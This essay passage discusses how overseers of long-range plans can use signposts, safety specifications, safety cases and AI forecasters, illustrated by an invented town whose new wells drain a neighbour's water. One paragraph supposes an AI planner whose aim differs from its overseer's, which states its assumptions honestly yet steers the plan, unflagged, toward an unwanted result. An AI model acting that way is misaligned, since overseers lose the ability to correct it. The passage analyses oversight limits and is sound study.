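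Haasnoot and colleagues allow for signposts that track unintended effects, and the council could make good use of one here by measuring the water level in the neighbour's wells. The readings would decline steadily from the first year, with far less noise than the river's. If the neighbour needed six years to build its own desalination plant, the alarm would have to come by year 4, when 42 of the 70 units were left, and that trigger would be easy to set and read.

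Such a checkpoint would help only if somebody had thought of the neighbour. A plan can miss its target in a limited number of ways, but its possible side effects are almost unlimited, so the planners have to choose which side effects to watch. They could detect some they had not foreseen by monitoring something more general, such as whether the region pumps out more water than the rain replaces. They could also invite complaints, but wildlife and future residents cannot complain, and current residents would probably complain late, since most people notice a falling water table only when their taps run dry.

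A signpost also helps only if the people who read it are willing to act. The council answers to its own voters, who get cheap water for as long as the pumping continues, so it may not want to stop. When the people who read a signpost benefit from the activity causing the harm, it would be better to agree on a trigger with the neighbour in advance, or to have a regulator with power over both towns, than to rely on the council's good intentions.

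The strongest defense of checkpoints is that the council chose a poor objective. If the plan's objective is that neither town runs short, then the assumption that the groundwater can supply both becomes load-bearing. The planners' first calculation will show that this assumption is false, because 27 is more than 20, and RAND's method then works as usual. This defense is correct, but the main objection still holds, because the protection comes from the objective and not from watching the assumptions.

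The same is true of formal proofs. The researcher davidad sketched a more mathematical scheme related to Drexler's in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but now considers that draft largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the general form of a safety guarantee, which consists of a model of the world, a *safety specification* that scores a way of acting from 0 to 1 within that model, and a program that calculates or estimates the score. The well plan could score close to 1 if the specification is that the first town always has enough water, but the same plan in the same model would score close to 0 if the specification is that both towns do. Both scores would be correct, and the first would not fall even if the model predicted the neighbour's shortage in detail.

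Safety cases have an advantage here because they start from the harm to avoid rather than the aim to achieve. UL 4600 separates safety indicators from ordinary measures of performance for this reason. But the harm still has to be defined. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. A small town's loss of half its water would probably fall below that threshold.

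Dividing the work among several systems does not remove the problem either. One reader's comment on *The Open Agency Model* points out that a system can drift toward an outcome nobody wants even if all its parts are well behaved, much as a company of decent people can do harm. In the town's case, this could happen even if one program ran the pumps efficiently, another kept to the budget, and a third reported the water level accurately. Drexler leaves room to correct this. In his later summary, monitoring feeds back into the choice of ends as well as means, and one of the critics could argue for whoever lives nearby.

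A planning team could do something similar by reversing the premortem. Its members would imagine that the plan has succeeded completely, rather than failed, and write down who is worse off. An overseer can ask an AI planner the same question, and ideally also ask a second model that had no part in the plan. Someone who asked it about the wells would have a good chance of thinking of the neighbour. But the answer is a prediction of what the plan will do, made before it starts, and checkpoints were meant to replace such predictions.

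The problem is worse if the planner's aim differs from the overseer's. Such a planner could declare every assumption truthfully and propose excellent signposts, and the plan would still proceed, without raising an alarm, toward a result the overseer did not want. Shaping and hedging actions would make that result more likely.

So the fifth premise is reasonable only for plans whose effects are small, local and easy to reverse, or whose objectives already include everyone they might seriously affect. For other plans, the overseer has to find out at least roughly what success would do. This is still easier than predicting the whole plan. The council would need to know only that successful wells would take water the neighbour depends on, not how likely the wells were to succeed or when the neighbour's supply would fail.

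### How good prediction has become

AI has made short-range forecasting much cheaper and better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. One system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

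The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the Institute also lists this limitation.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. But people still took the top four places when Wilson ranked all the participants individually.

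We can infer little from this about a plan that runs for 20 years. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits its forecasts, but a 20-year forecast takes 20 years to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says it is unclear whether accuracy on short, well-defined questions carries over to long-range and vaguer ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) likewise calls excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

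There is only modest evidence on how well people forecast a few years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts predict risks to humanity and related developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. An overseer therefore cannot assume that either kind of forecaster will be more accurate.

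Forecasts about AI have been particularly poor. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI solved one within months. An overseer therefore has unusually good reason to keep monitoring a plan that depends on what AI will be able to do in five years.

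### Whether better forecasts make signposts unnecessary

An overseer may still need a signpost when forecasts are accurate on average. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 similar towns a 20 per cent chance that its river will fail, and 20 rivers do fail. The forecasts were calibrated, but no council could tell from them whether its own river would fail.

A sharper forecaster might give 20 of the towns an 80 per cent chance and the other 80 a 5 per cent chance. If these forecasts are also calibrated, 16 rivers fail in the first group and 4 in the second, again 20 in all. For the invented town, building a desalination plant at once was worthwhile if the chance of failure was above about 32 per cent, so the 20 high-risk towns should build now and have little need for a gauge to decide. The other 80 should wait, but four of them will run short, so all 80 still need to watch their rivers. Better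 forecasts reduce the number of assumptions that need signposts, but they remove the need only when they are nearly certain.

Forecasting may do more to help planners choose signposts. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a method of generating questions about long-term uncertainties. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly about risks from advanced AI, to find earlier events that would be most informative about a distant outcome. A planner could use the same approach for a water plan by asking how likely the plan is to fail if a signpost gives a bad reading in year 3, and if it gives a good one. The signpost is worth watching if the answers are 60 and 10 per cent, but nearly useless if they are 22 and 18 per cent.

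Ten signposts with two possible readings each have 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that nobody would ask people for that many forecasts, but getting them from an AI system would cost only somewhat more. Planners could therefore look for pairs of bad readings that matter only when they occur together, such as the failure of both a river and a neighbour's supply.

These are all conditional forecasts, and Alexander reports that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people. When AI models had to pick informative intermediate questions for prediction markets, their choices also changed the final forecasts very little.

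Choosing a signpost is at least easier than choosing a shaping action, because a signpost only has to correlate with the failure, while a shaping action has to affect its cause. Water rationing upstream may be a good sign that the town's river will be low next year, but persuading people upstream to stop rationing would not raise the river. Alexander describes how the Institute is studying forecasts of causes with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing, play on and compare the results, which they can't do with real history.

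*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, by someone who makes forecasts for decision-makers, argues that greater speed and accuracy alone will not make forecasts useful to them. A trigger could give a forecast a definite use. For example, the council might agree to get a monthly estimate of the chance of the river failing from an independent AI forecaster, and to reconsider the desalination plant whenever that estimate exceeds 32 per cent.

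The council would then depend on a forecaster whose reasoning it might not be able to follow. But it could test the forecaster by asking it to predict next month's river flow, next season's rainfall and the outcome of the farms' application for more water, and checking each prediction against what happened. A good record on those questions would give the council some reason to trust the forecaster's assessment of the river's current state, but would be much weaker evidence for its forecast for year 20.
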